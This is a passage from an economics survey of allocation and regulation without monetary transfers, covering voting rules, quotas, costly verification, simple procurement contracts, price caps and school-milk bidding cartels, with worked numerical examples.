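- Under an option, agent 2 can buy the good from agent 1 at the price a, whether or not agent 1 agrees.

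No money is lost in either case. Agent 1 can receive the whole payment because its own report doesn't affect the price. The option treats all types of agent 1 alike and divides the types of agent 2 into two groups. Agent 1 may lose the good even when it values it at more than a, which is allowed because agent 1 didn't own the good and still receives a positive payment. An owner could refuse to sell, which is why bilateral trade allows only a posted price.

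When both agents have the same distribution, the two forms do equally well and the best price is the mean value, which is 1/2 for uniform values. Under the option, heir 2 buys the painting half of the time and values it at 3/4 on average in those cases. Otherwise heir 1 keeps it and values it at 1/2 on average. The surplus is therefore ½ · ¾ + ½ · ½ = 0.625.

| Rule | Average value to the recipient | Money lost | Surplus |
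|---|---|---|---|
| d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Best posted price or option | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Always the same heir | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Second-price auction | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Even ignoring the reports is better than the auction. Drexl and Kleiner prove that, under the hazard-rate condition, ignoring the reports is better than any dominant-strategy mechanism that always gives the good to the agent who values it more. A lottery was optimal under a similar condition when every payment was wasted. Here the heirs can do better than a lottery because the price heir 2 pays isn't wasted.

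### What the hazard-rate condition does

A more complicated mechanism could use several prices, so that agent 2 needs a higher value to win against a higher report by agent 1. Suppose the designer raises one of these thresholds slightly, from β, and leaves the rebates unchanged. Types of agent 2 right at the threshold lose the good but are no worse off, because they were paying their full value for it. Agent 1 gains, because it either gets the good or pays less for it, and this benefit is proportional to f(β). But all types of agent 2 above the threshold now pay more, and that money is lost, at a cost proportional to 1 − F(β).

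Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile when the hazard rate is high enough. If the hazard rate never falls and the first small increase helps, further increases help too. If the first increase doesn't help, the designer should consider lowering the threshold. Either way, no threshold should stay strictly between its neighbours, so the designer can keep merging thresholds until only a posted price or an option remains.

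If the hazard rate falls somewhere, losing some money can be worthwhile. Drexl and Kleiner give an example with a density that drops sharply at 1/2, though as printed it doesn't integrate to one. Suppose instead that 90% of values are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 and 10% between 1/2 and 1. The best posted price or option uses a price of 0.3 and yields 0.381. A mechanism that also gives agent 2 the good when x₂ is at least 0.5 and x₁ is between 0.3 and 0.5 yields 0.384. This addition loses 0.2 whenever x₂ is at least 0.5 and x₁ is above 0.3, which happens less than 5% of the time.

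Drexl and Kleiner also simulated 500 randomly drawn cases for each of three families of distributions. The best posted price or option achieved about 92% of the surplus the agents could have had under full information on average, and about 75% in the worst case.

Allowing lotteries would change little. In 6,000 simulated cases, the best mechanism without lotteries was as good as the best with them about 97% of the time, and was never more than 0.9% worse. Whenever a lottery was strictly better, the best mechanism lost some money.

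A looser budget would matter far more. If the budget only had to balance on average, the heirs could hold a second-price auction and receive 1/6 each in advance, for a total equal to the average revenue of 1/3. They would then get the full 2/3, but someone else would have to cover the deficit whenever the winning payment was below 1/3. An average limit also restored separation for the buyer with a fixed fund. It doesn't restore efficiency in bilateral trade, though, because the traders need a subsidy even on average.

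The theorem covers only two agents. Drexl and Kleiner expect that the best mechanism for more agents still balances the budget, but they don't prove it. One reason to expect this is that a larger group can set aside one agent, hold a second-price auction among the rest, and give that agent the revenue. The set-aside agent's report doesn't affect the auction, so that agent has no reason to lie. With ten agents and uniform values, expected welfare is 0.900, compared with 0.909 at the first best. The nine bidders are fully separated, so in a large group a balanced budget and dominant strategies require very little pooling.

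### Why committees vote

Committees face a similar choice when they decide on a proposal. Some members gain from it and others lose, by amounts that only they know. In a majority vote, a member who gains 100 counts the same as one who gains 1, so the committee can reject a proposal that would benefit it as a whole.

The committee could use payments to measure how strongly members feel. Under the pivotal mechanism, it adopts the proposal if the reported gains and losses add up to more than zero. A member is pivotal if the decision would change if they reported zero instead. Pivotal members pay for the loss they impose on the others by changing the decision. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy and the decision is efficient, but the committee loses the money.

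In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner (2018) ask whether the members would do better without payments. They consider mechanisms without lotteries in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy, there is never a deficit, and members are willing to take part. The decision must also be anonymous, meaning that it depends on the reports and not on who made them.

Under these conditions, the committee can't return any of the money. For example, suppose two members of a committee of three report a gain of 2 and a loss of 1. If the third member also reports a gain of 2, the total is 3, and the committee would still adopt the proposal if any one of the three reported zero instead. No one is pivotal, so no one pays, and there is no money for a rebate. The third member's rebate can't depend on its own report, so the rebate must be zero whatever that member reports. Drexl and Kleiner show that, whatever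 the others report, each member can make a report that leaves no one pivotal. The budget therefore balances only if the strength of a member's preference never makes it pivotal, and the decision must then be a vote with a fixed threshold.

Voting is also the best choice if the hazard rate never falls as supporters' gains get larger and a mirror-image condition holds for opponents' losses. The reasoning is the same as for the heirs. Each member faces a cut-off at which their report changes the decision. The committee does best by moving that cut-off either to zero or to the end of the range of types, so only the sign of a member's value matters, and all supporters are pooled together, as are all opponents.

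The number of votes required depends on how strongly the two sides feel on average. If supporters gain g on average, opponents lose ℓ on average, and there are n members, the committee should adopt the proposal when at least

nℓ/(g + ℓ)

members vote for it. With ten members, g = 1 and ℓ = 2, this is 6.67, so the proposal needs seven votes. If gains and losses are symmetric, a simple majority is best.

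In Drexl and Kleiner's example, two members have values for a proposal that are uniform between −3 and 3. With full information, the proposal would be worth 1 to them on average. The pivotal mechanism makes the same decisions but loses half of that in payments, leaving 0.5. If the proposal needs both votes, it is worth 0.75.

This result depends on anonymity. With four such members, the best vote yields 1.125, compared with 1.4 under full information. The committee could instead exclude one member from the decision, use the pivotal mechanism for the other three, and give their payments to the excluded member. This yields 1.219. Choosing the excluded member by lottery would give all members the same prospects beforehand. The case for voting therefore depends on ruling out both unequal treatment and lotteries, and some committees may prefer the lottery.

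The pivotal mechanism is better than voting in some other cases. It is optimal if values are independent and the hazard rates fall instead of rising. It can also be better when there is uncertainty about the whole population. Suppose a proposal may be either very good or very bad on balance, but the expected number of opponents is the same in both cases. The vote count then doesn't help distinguish the two cases, so no voting threshold works well. Payments under the pivotal mechanism shrink towards zero as the committee grows, so it does better than every voting rule in a large enough committee.

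Simple majority voting has another advantage, which may help explain why committees use it. Whatever the members' values, at least half of them do at least as well under a simple majority as under any other mechanism Drexl and Kleiner allow, because the winning side gets the decision it wants and pays nothing. Total surplus isn't necessarily higher, since the minority may feel much more strongly.

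### Redistribution among people who can buy or sell

Trade is inefficient in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting partly because the seller owns the whole good. Suppose instead that each heir owns half of the painting. With d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments, an heir who values the painting at v has an expected payoff of v²/2 + 1/6, which is always more than v/2, the value of their half. Both heirs would therefore take part, and the painting would go to the one who values it more.

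*Optimal Design for Redistributions among Endogenous Buyers and Sellers* (Kang and Zheng, 2022) studies a large population in which everyone starts with an equal share of some resource. Each person can sell up to one unit or buy up to B more. The mechanism cannot run a deficit, total purchases must equal total sales, and everyone must be willing to take part. A planner gives different weights to the welfare of different types, for instance because people who place certain values on the resource tend to be poorer.

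Kang and Zheng prove that in this setting the budget constraint never restricts the planner. Incentive compatibility requires that net purchases not fall as a person's value rises. So every buyer values the resource at least as much as every seller does. The planner can buy at the highest seller's value and sell at the lowest buyer's value without running a deficit. This argument fails when people can't choose their role, because some buyers may then have lower values than some sellers.

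What remains is an ironing problem. The virtual value is

V(t) = t − (W(t) − F(t))/f(t),

where W(t) is the share of the planner's total weight that goes to types up to t. If the planner weights everyone equally, W equals F, V(t) is simply t, and a single market price is best. With other weights, a single price is still best as long as V stays below its level at the market-clearing price for all lower types and above it for all higher types. If not, the planner pools an interval of types around that price. The optimal mechanism never needs more than three tiers or two prices. The lowest types sell everything, the highest buy as much as they can, and the planner rations those in the middle to a common quantity. Kang and Zheng contrast this with earlier models with fixed roles or a separate private market, in which the optimum may need four or five tiers.

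For example, let values be uniform between 0 and 1 and let B = 1. The market-clearing price is 1/2. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to people with values between 0.4 and 0.6 and no weight to anyone else. At a price of 1/2, these people gain only 0.05 on average from trade. The planner does best by buying shares at 1/4, selling them at 3/4, and dividing the profit of 1/8 per person equally among everyone. People with values between 1/4 and 3/4 then keep their original shares and receive 1/8 each.

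| Value | Gain at a single price of 1/2 | Gain with three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 |

Only people with values between 0.375 and 0.625 gain from the change, and the average gain across the population falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The planner pools the middle types to help them, and the budget would also balance at the single price. If the planner instead cared equally about everyone with a value between 0.2 and 0.8, V would rise throughout and the single price would be best.

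## What can take the place of money in telling types apart?

Some designers can't use payments. A university doesn't usually auction computer time to its researchers, and a research council doesn't sell its grants. If the designer has a single good that everyone wants, each agent reports whichever type has the best chance of getting it. Incentive compatibility then requires every type to have the same chance, so the reports are useless. To separate types, the designer needs a substitute for payments.

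### A second good

*Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money* (Cavallo, 2014) uses a plentiful good in place of money. Suppose a university has one fast computer and plenty of ordinary ones, and each researcher can use only one machine. An ordinary computer is worth 1 to everyone. The fast one is worth v to a researcher, and only that researcher knows v.

The university can ask the highest bidder to give up an ordinary computer for a chance of getting the fast one. If four researchers have values of 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, it sets this chance at 1 divided by the second-highest bid, or 1/1.8. The chance is worth v/1.8 to a researcher with value v, and an ordinary computer is worth 1, so the chance is worth more only if v is above 1.8. The other three researchers have no reason to outbid the first.

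The winner gets no computer 44% of the time, and nobody gains from that loss. The researchers' total expected value is 3 + 2/1.8, or 4.11. If the university assigned the fast computer at random and gave everyone else an ordinary one, the total would be 4.63. Since the winner's payment is wasted, the hazard-rate test applies again. Cavallo proves that if the hazard rate rises with value, no mechanism in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy does better than random assignment. A lottery that can leave the winner with nothing can help when a few researchers have very high values. In one of Cavallo's examples with two agents, it raises the expected total from 3 to 3.17.

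The results are much better if someone else can use the ordinary computers that winners give up. Suppose no researcher values the fast computer at more than four ordinary ones. The university can sell four tickets, each with a one-quarter chance of winning it. Each of the four highest bidders gives up an ordinary computer with a probability equal to a quarter of the fifth-highest bid. In a large group, the four highest values are all close to the maximum, so it hardly matters which ticket wins. But a researcher can't give up more than one ordinary computer, and this limit works like a budget. If values have no upper limit, no fixed number of tickets guarantees that what ticket holders must give up stays within that budget.

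### Posts that some people would refuse

Honarvar, Krysta and Tang (2026), in *Filling Positions Without Transfers*, consider an employer that can't vary wages between posts. Their main example is the US Peace Corps, which sends volunteers abroad on a small stipend. Everyone agrees on which posts are better, but each applicant has a private outside option and refuses any post worse than it. The employer cares about how many people accept each post.

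Differences in outside options make screening possible because they lead people to value poor posts differently. Someone with a good outside option would refuse a poor post, so a chance of getting one is worth nothing to them. The employer can offer a choice between a safe lottery, with a high chance of a modest post, and a risky one, with a lower chance of a good post. People with weak outside options are more inclined to choose the safe lottery.

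The alternative is to offer everyone the same lottery and let them refuse any post they don't want. Let F(x) be the share of applicants who would accept a post of quality x. The employer must then make 1/F(x) offers, on average, to fill one such post. Honarvar and colleagues prove that a common lottery is optimal if 1/F is convex, whichever posts the employer most wants to fill. The convexity condition holds if the density of outside options never rises, and for many familiar distributions, including the normal.

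For example, suppose there are equal numbers of posts with qualities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and one applicant per post. Applicants' outside options take the same four values with equal probability. Filling a post takes 4, 2, 1.33 or 1 offers, from the worst quality to the best, so 1/F is convex. Offering every post with equal probability fills 62.5% of them. The best common lottery fills all the posts in the top two groups, five-sixths of the next group and none of the worst, or 70.8% of all posts. If applicants could instead trade their chances of getting different posts, one possible outcome would fill 68.8%.

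To see why convexity matters, suppose the employer gives applicants with the weakest outside options a middling post instead of an even chance of a better or a worse one, which leaves them equally well off. The employer can then put the better and worse posts into everyone's lottery and take some middling posts out. This saves offers only if a better post and a worse post together take fewer offers to fill than two middling ones, which can't happen if 1/F is convex.

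Offering applicants a choice can fill more posts than a common lottery if few applicants have middling outside options. Let the posts have qualities 0, 1/2 and 1, again in equal numbers, and let the probabilities of the corresponding outside options be 1/3, 1/12 and 7/12. Filling a post of each quality now takes 3, 2.4 and 1 offers on average. The best common lottery fills 61.1% of posts. The employer can fill 66.7% by offering a choice between the middle post for certain and an even chance of the best one. Applicants with no outside option are indifferent between the two and can take the middle post. The others gain nothing from the middle post, so they choose the chance of the best one.

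Screening is harder here than in most of the earlier problems because an applicant can deviate twice. Someone with a good outside option can choose the lottery meant for people with weak outside options and then refuse any poor post it produces. So it isn't enough to deter each type from imitating its nearest neighbours.

An employer that only wants to fill as many posts as possible can run the common lottery by drawing applicants in random order and letting each choose from the posts that remain. Everyone faces the same lottery, but their refusals lead to different outcomes. The result doesn't cover an employer that wants to maximise the applicants' welfare.

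### A quota of strong claims

An agent who faces many similar decisions can gain influence over one by giving up influence over another. Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, final version 2007) shows that this can replace money almost completely when there are enough decisions.

In their voting example, a committee of two must accept or reject a proposal. Each member's value for it is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. When they disagree, the member with the stronger preference should get their way. But if the committee asks how strongly they feel, both will claim to feel strongly. The best it can do under rules that treat both members and both outcomes alike is to vote and toss a coin to break ties. When a member who feels strongly disagrees with one who doesn't, the coin gives the wrong result half the time.

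Now suppose there are two proposals, and each member may claim a strong preference on only one. A member who feels strongly about just one has no reason to lie, because claiming a strong preference on the other would give up influence where the member values it more. A member who feels equally strongly about both has to pick one at random. In an extended version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) calculate that this cuts the chance of a wrong result in such a disagreement from 1/2 to 1/4.

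With K proposals, each member must claim a strong preference on exactly K/2 of them. In this example, the chance of a wrong result equals the average share of proposals on which the quota forces a member to misstate the strength of their preference.

| Number of proposals | Chance of a wrong result when one member feels more strongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 100 | 4% |
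| 400 | 2% |

In the general version, the designer chooses a decision rule that is efficient on average. Each agent must then report each type as often as the designer expects it to occur. An agent could still swap two reports, claiming a strong preference where its preference is weak and vice versa. But the swap doesn't change how often the agent reports each type, so it doesn't affect the other agents on average. If the swap made this agent better off, the original rule wouldn't have been efficient, because the designer could have improved it for this agent without making anyone else worse off.

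There is therefore an equilibrium in which agents lie only as much as the quota forces them to, and the share of forced lies falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound on these lies, but the theorem still holds with a looser bound.

The method also works for a buyer and a seller, although Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a single trade can't be fully efficient. If the two bargain over many items with independent values, they can make almost all the worthwhile trades. A seller who values every item highly might lose by taking part, so the mechanism has to let traders withdraw. Anyone who withdraws must give up the whole package, because otherwise traders could lie and then reject only the trades they disliked. The chance that anyone wants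 to withdraw becomes very small as the number of items grows.

In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) show that with enough decisions, quotas can implement exactly the decision rules that transfers could implement in a single decision. So quotas can replace missing money, but they can't remove pooling that incentive compatibility would require even with unlimited transfers.

A quota can also be wrong. A grading curve forces a teacher to choose which students get an A, but every student in the class may deserve one. Ball and Kattwinkel calculate that if a doctor has 100 patients and the limit on prescriptions is well chosen, at most five patients on average would get the wrong medication. If the doctor has many patients and the regulator underestimates the share who need the drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong medication. The error can be larger when there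 are more than two types. For example, a teacher with too few As may have to move some A students down to B, which pushes some B students down to C.

Every way of linking decisions requires the designer to know how common each type is. But unlike d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments, quotas don't require the designer to know what agents believe about one another. An agent knows that the others' reports must fill their quotas, whatever it believes about their true preferences.

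### Checking the claims

The substitutes for money discussed so far work because agents' preferences differ. A funding agency may have nothing to offer except the grant, which every researcher wants, but it can investigate a researcher's claim at a cost. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies this problem for a principal that can check an agent's type perfectly and withhold the good from a liar.

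They find that the principal should use a favoured-agent rule. The principal chooses one agent to favour and sets a threshold. If every other agent reports a value below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good without a check. Otherwise the principal checks the agent who reports the highest value, who may be the favoured agent, and gives that agent the good if the report is true. When checking costs differ between agents, the principal uses each agent's reported value minus the cost of checking that agent. Every optimal mechanism is essentially either the best rule of this kind or a random choice among equally good ones.

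Suppose two researchers have projects with values uniform between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. The agency favours the first. If the second reports x, the agency can give the grant to the first without a check, for an average value of 1/2. Or it can check the researcher with the higher report, for an average net value of (1 + x²)/2 − 0.08. These values are equal at x = 0.4, which is the best threshold.

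| Rule | Agency's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Random choice, no checks | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher report | 0.587 |
| Favoured-agent rule | 0.608 |
| Values known to the agency | 0.667 |

Neither researcher can gain by lying. If the second researcher has a value below 0.4 and exaggerates it, the agency either gives the grant to the first or checks the second and finds the lie. The first can't influence whether the second reports a value above the threshold, and if the second does, the agency checks any false claim by the first to have the better project.

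Favouring one agent reduces the number of checks needed. If the first researcher has a high value and the second a low one, the agency doesn't need to confirm the first's claim because the first gets the grant anyway. The principal should tend to favour an agent who is expensive to check, whose values are generally higher, or whose values are less risky. The rule still pools low types, since a researcher's chance of getting the grant is the same for all values below 0.4. That chance is 40% for the first researcher and zero for the second.

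### When a liar keeps part of the benefit

Sometimes a principal can't take back everything a liar has gained. For example, an employer may discover a false claim only after paying someone for a year. In *Essays in Mechanism Design*, Li (2017) adds this limit to the problem and finds that the principal may have to pool the highest types as well as the lowest.

Suppose a liar who gets the good and is caught keeps 10% of its benefit. Then the lowest type's chance of getting the good must be at least a tenth of the highest type's. Otherwise the lowest type would claim the highest value, even if the principal was sure to check. In the two-researcher example, the agency can treat both researchers alike by choosing at random when both values are below 0.4. The highest type is then certain to win, and the lowest type has a 20% chance, which is above the required 10%.

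With three researchers and the same threshold, the lowest type's chance falls to about 5%. It would lie, because it could expect to keep 10% of the benefit by claiming the highest value. To prevent this, the agency pools more types at the bottom, which raises the lowest type's chance, and some at the top, which lowers the highest type's. The table gives the best thresholds when a check costs 0.072, which keeps the ratio of cost to punishment at 0.08.

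| Number of researchers | Pooled at the bottom | Pooled at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 0.40 | None |
| 3 | Below 0.52 | Above 0.90 |
| 4 | Below 0.68 | Above 0.83 |
| 5 | Below 0.76 | Above 0.80 |
| 6 or more | Below 0.79 | Above 0.79 |

With six or more researchers, the two ranges meet and only two groups remain. Li shows that the agency can then shortlist everyone who reports a value above the threshold, add the others with some probability, and pick the winner from the list at random.

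Limited punishment also restricts favouritism. Under the favoured-agent rule, the second researcher has no chance if their value is low, so they lose nothing by lying. With two researchers, if a caught liar keeps 10% of the benefit, the agency has to give each researcher at least a 10% chance, whatever their type.

With a weaker punishment, the principal needs more checks to deter the same lie. The principal may therefore prefer to give low types a better chance of being chosen, which reduces their reason to exaggerate, so a weaker punishment doesn't always lead to more pooling at the top. If checks are expensive enough relative to the punishment, the principal should never check and should choose at random. In the uniform example, this happens when the cost of a check, divided by the share of the benefit the principal can take back, reaches 0.5.

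### Combining checks with hurdles

Organisations often impose tedious applications as well as checks. In *Costly Verification and Money Burning*, Patel and Urgun (2024) ask how an organisation should combine the two when time spent on applications is lost to both the applicant and the organisation. They find that the optimal mechanism either uses only checks and pools low types, as before, or uses both instruments and separates every type.

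In the second form, types whose value is below the cost of a check face only hurdles, which increase with the value they claim. All higher types face the same hurdle, and their probability of being checked increases with the value they claim. Checks separate high types from one another at a lower cost than hurdles would, but the hurdle is still needed to deter low types, who lose little if the principal catches them lying and withholds the good.

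The following version for two managers who want the same equipment produces this pattern. The manager who reports the higher value wins. If the other manager's reported value is below the cost of a check, the winner does paperwork that costs as much as that value, and the principal doesn't check. If it is above that cost, the principal checks the winner and requires no paperwork. A manager whose own value is below the cost of a check can beat only lower reports, so they face only paperwork. Managers with values above that cost sometimes face paperwork and sometimes a check, and the average amount of paperwork is the same for all of them.

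Whether this is better than pooling depends on the distribution of values and the cost of a check. The table assumes two managers whose values are drawn from F(v) = 1 − (1 + v)⁻³, the distribution with a falling hazard rate from the discussion of wasted payments.

| Cost of a check | Lottery | Hurdles only | Checks only, with pooling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.626 |
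| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.606 |

With uniform values and a check cost of 0.08, adding hurdles to checks would lower the yield from 0.608 to 0.593.

For some distributions, however, another rule does better than both forms. If F(v) = √v for values between 0 and 1 and a check costs 0.9, each form yields about 0.333. A rule that treats all values above 1/16 as tied yields 0.368 using only hurdles, even though it pools the high types.

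These substitutes for money all rely on something that types value differently or that can be observed. Researchers differ in how much they would give up for the fast computer, applicants in which posts they would refuse, and committee members in which decisions they most want to win. A check works even when every type wants the good equally, because it reveals the type directly.

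## How much is lost by pooling, and does it appear in practice?

In the procurement example with a fund of 0.5, a single contract gave the regulator a payoff of 0.500, compared with 0.522 from the best schedule. Economists have looked for more general comparisons of this kind, and a few have estimated the loss for real industries. Most of this work assumes a buyer who can pay freely but offers only one or two contracts, so it measures the loss from simple contracts, whatever the reason for using them.

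### What one or two contracts can achieve

In *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, Rogerson (2003) considered a buyer who needs one unit of a good and can observe what it finally costs the supplier. Only the supplier knows its innate cost, which it can reduce through effort that the buyer can't see. Laffont and Tirole had shown in 1986 that such a buyer does best with a continuous range of contracts, each reimbursing a different share of the final cost. Rogerson's buyer offers only two contracts. One pays a fixed price, so the supplier keeps everything it saves, and the other reimburses exactly the final cost, so the supplier makes no effort and earns no rent.

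*Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts* (Chu and Sappington, 2007) reports that when innate costs are uniformly distributed, as Rogerson assumed, the pair of contracts secures at least three quarters of the gain from the optimal menu. The gain is the reduction in the buyer's expected spending compared with offering only reimbursement.

This figure comes from a model in which saving y costs the supplier y²/(4k) in effort. The best saving is 2k, which costs k in effort and leaves a net gain of k. Suppose innate costs are spread evenly over a range of width Δ, with Δ at least 2k, and the fixed price attracts suppliers in the lowest s of that range. The least efficient of these suppliers earns no profit, and each of the others earns a rent equal to its cost advantage over that supplier. The rent averages s/2, so the buyer's expected gain is (s/Δ)(k − s/2). This is largest at s = k, where it equals k²/(2Δ).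 Under the optimal menu, the saving falls gradually from 2k for the most efficient supplier to zero for a supplier whose cost is 2k higher, and the expected gain is 2k²/(3Δ). The fixed price therefore achieves 3/4 of the optimal gain.

The same model shows how well a single contract does if every supplier must be willing to accept it. The table gives the share of the optimal menu's gain that each option achieves with uniform costs. A cost-sharing contract pays a lump sum plus a fixed fraction of the final cost.

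| Spread of innate costs, Δ | One fixed price | One cost-sharing contract | Fixed price or reimbursement | Cost sharing or reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4k | 98% | 99.6% | 98% | 99.6% |
| k | 86% | 96% | 86% | 96% |
| 2k | 0% | 75% | 75% | 89% |
| 4k | Negative | 0% | 75% | 89% |

A single fixed price pools the suppliers completely, since they all deliver the same good for the same payment. The buyer loses little from this when the suppliers' costs differ by less than the amount they can save through effort. When costs differ by more, a price high enough to attract the least efficient supplier leaves the others so much rent that the buyer would do better to reimburse every supplier's costs. In that case, adding one alternative contract recovers most of the loss.

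The choice of which two contracts to offer matters more when high costs are common. Suppose the spread is 10k and only one supplier in sixteen has a cost in the lower half of the range. For such a case, Chu and Sappington calculate that Rogerson's pair secures 19% of the optimal gain, while a choice between cost sharing and reimbursement secures 80%. The ideal policy here gets a modest saving from a wide range of suppliers. A fixed price gets the full saving from each supplier that accepts it, but it must be high to attract high-cost suppliers, which leaves large rents to those with lower costs.

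Chu and Sappington prove that the cost-sharing pair secures at least 2/e (about 73.6%) of the optimal gain for a family of distributions that includes the uniform. They also simulated bell-shaped distributions. In the most extreme case they report, Rogerson's pair secured only 1% of the gain, while the cost-sharing pair secured about 78%.

Even a second contract may add little in some applications. In *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies*, Brown and Sappington (2018) studied how to motivate electricity distributors to control the costs of local energy projects. They found that letting the distributor choose among cost-sharing policies typically brings minimal gains over a single well-designed policy.

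### An estimate for American electric utilities

In *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation*, Abito (2020) estimated the gains from an optimal menu with data on US electric utilities from 1988 to 1999. State regulators set prices in proceedings called rate cases to cover costs and a return on investment. Prices then stayed essentially fixed until the next case. A utility therefore had a reason to save fuel between rate cases, but not during one, when higher costs could lead to higher prices. Abito found that, other things equal, fuel efficiency was more than 4% lower in rate-case years.

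This difference lets Abito estimate innate costs and effort separately. Abito assumes that a utility makes no effort during a rate case and the efficient effort afterwards. Its costs during the rate case therefore reveal its type, and the change in costs afterwards shows how burdensome effort is. Abito used these estimates to simulate what would happen if the regulator offered Laffont and Tirole's optimal menu instead.

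The optimal menu would have raised welfare by $686 million a year, equivalent to an 11% cut in electricity prices. Part of the gain would have come from lower pollution. Sulphur dioxide emissions were about 30% above the efficient level and would have fallen to 5% above it. A choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement would have secured at least 65% of the gain.

Two contracts do well here because the estimated costs have a long tail of very inefficient firms. A fixed price high enough to cover their costs would give large rents to all the other firms. The regulator can instead set a lower price and reimburse the costs of firms that refuse it.

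The estimate depends on assumptions about effort, the damage from a ton of sulphur dioxide ($100) and the cost of raising a dollar of public money (30 cents). The data are also limited. Only 26 firms had at least two rate cases that began and ended in the period, so Abito treated different rate cases of the same firm as separate firms. The $686 million is the difference between the optimal menu and a system that gave utilities weak incentives, so it doesn't measure what regulators lose by being unable to pay firms.

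### What is the power to pay worth?

In the linear-demand examples with equal weights on profit and consumer surplus, the best price cap achieved between 75% and 92% of the surplus available with transfers. *Empirical Evaluation of Regulatory Regimes in Local Telecommunications Markets* (Gasmi, Laffont and Sharkey, 1999) makes this comparison for local telephone service. Gasmi and colleagues generated cost data from an engineering model of a telephone network, fitted a cost function to the data, and calibrated consumer demand and the burden of effort. This allowed them to calculate the social value of transfers and of good cost audits, and to see how the ranking of regulatory regimes depends on the cost of public funds. According to Chu and Sappington, the result that most struck Gasmi and colleagues was the "reasonably good performance" of a linear cost-sharing scheme.

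Armstrong and Sappington describe two policies for a regulator who observes a firm over many periods. Under the first, the regulator pays no subsidy and allows any prices that, at the previous period's quantities, would bring in no more than the firm spent in that period. Under the second, the regulator pays the firm for any increase in consumer surplus that its new prices create, and takes back its profit from the previous period. The second policy leads the firm to charge its marginal cost immediately, but requires large payments at the start.

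Thomas Lyon's 1996 simulations suggest that the first policy, modified to remove the firm's reason to inflate its costs, often yields higher welfare once the cost of the subsidies is included. The power to pay need not be harmful, since a regulator can choose not to use it, but its benefit can be small when public money is expensive.

### How price caps work in practice

*Price-cap regulation* (Cowan, 2002) describes price caps, which date from the 1980s and have since been applied around the world. The regulator usually limits the average price of a group of services and lets the firm choose the individual prices. The average can rise at a set rate for several years, often general inflation adjusted by a fixed percentage. Under the older rate-of-return system, the regulator sets the prices and adjusts them when costs change.

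A firm under a price cap may charge different prices for different services, and the regulator resets the cap every few years. If the regulator bases the new cap on the firm's recent costs, prices eventually follow costs. Firms with different costs then share the same cap only between reviews.

Frequent reviews keep prices close to costs, but they give the firm less reason to cut costs, since lower costs lead to lower prices at the next review. Armstrong and Sappington conclude that reviews should be frequent if the firm can't influence its costs, and rare if consumers hardly respond to prices.

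The spread of price caps is only weak evidence for the theory of regulation without transfers. In Amador and Bagwell's model, regulators use caps because they can't pay the firm, but real regulators may adopt them to encourage cost-cutting instead.

A regulator that can't pay firms from public funds can still offer them a menu of contracts, because it can vary how much each firm may collect from its customers. UK regulators have offered such menus. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) traces their approach to a variant of Laffont and Tirole's model, in which low-cost companies prefer a contract with strong incentives and high-cost companies prefer one with weak incentives. So a lack of public money does not by itself explain why a regulator treats all firms alike.

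### Two milk cartels

Bidding rings offer a more direct comparison, because some can pay their members and others can't. In *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions*, Pesendorfer (2000) examined the cartels that supplied milk to schools in Florida and the Dallas–Fort Worth area of Texas during the 1980s. School boards awarded each contract to the lowest sealed bid. All ten accused firms in Florida and all seven in Texas pleaded guilty to rigging bids. One Florida indictment described compensation to a firm for submitting rigged bids, but Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of side payments in Texas.

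With one contract and no side payments, a ring must give each member a chance of winning that doesn't depend on its costs. But the Texas boards awarded 136 contracts a year, so a ring can limit how many of them each member claims to want strongly, much as a committee does with a quota. In Pesendorfer's model, each member ranks the contracts by how much it wants them, and each contract goes to the member that ranks it highest, with ties broken at random.

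Suppose a ring has two members whose costs are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent across contracts. With m contracts and no side payments, the average cost of the chosen supplier is 1/3 + 1/(6m). With a single contract this is 1/2, the same as under a lottery. As the number of contracts grows, it falls towards 1/3, the average cost with side payments. With 136 contracts, the ring loses less than 1% of what side payments could have added over a lottery.

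A ring without side payments has to give every member a steady share of the contracts. With side payments, a ring can instead let a member win few contracts in one year and compensate that member with money. The table shows the percentage of all contracts that three of the larger members won in each state.

| Firm | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, firm 1 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 16.9 |
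| Florida, firm 3 | 13.3 | 23.1 | 5.0 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| Florida, firm 4 | 8.6 | 33.3 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| Texas, firm 1 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 21.5 |
| Texas, firm 3 | 20.5 | 17.7 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Texas, firm 4 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 14.1 |

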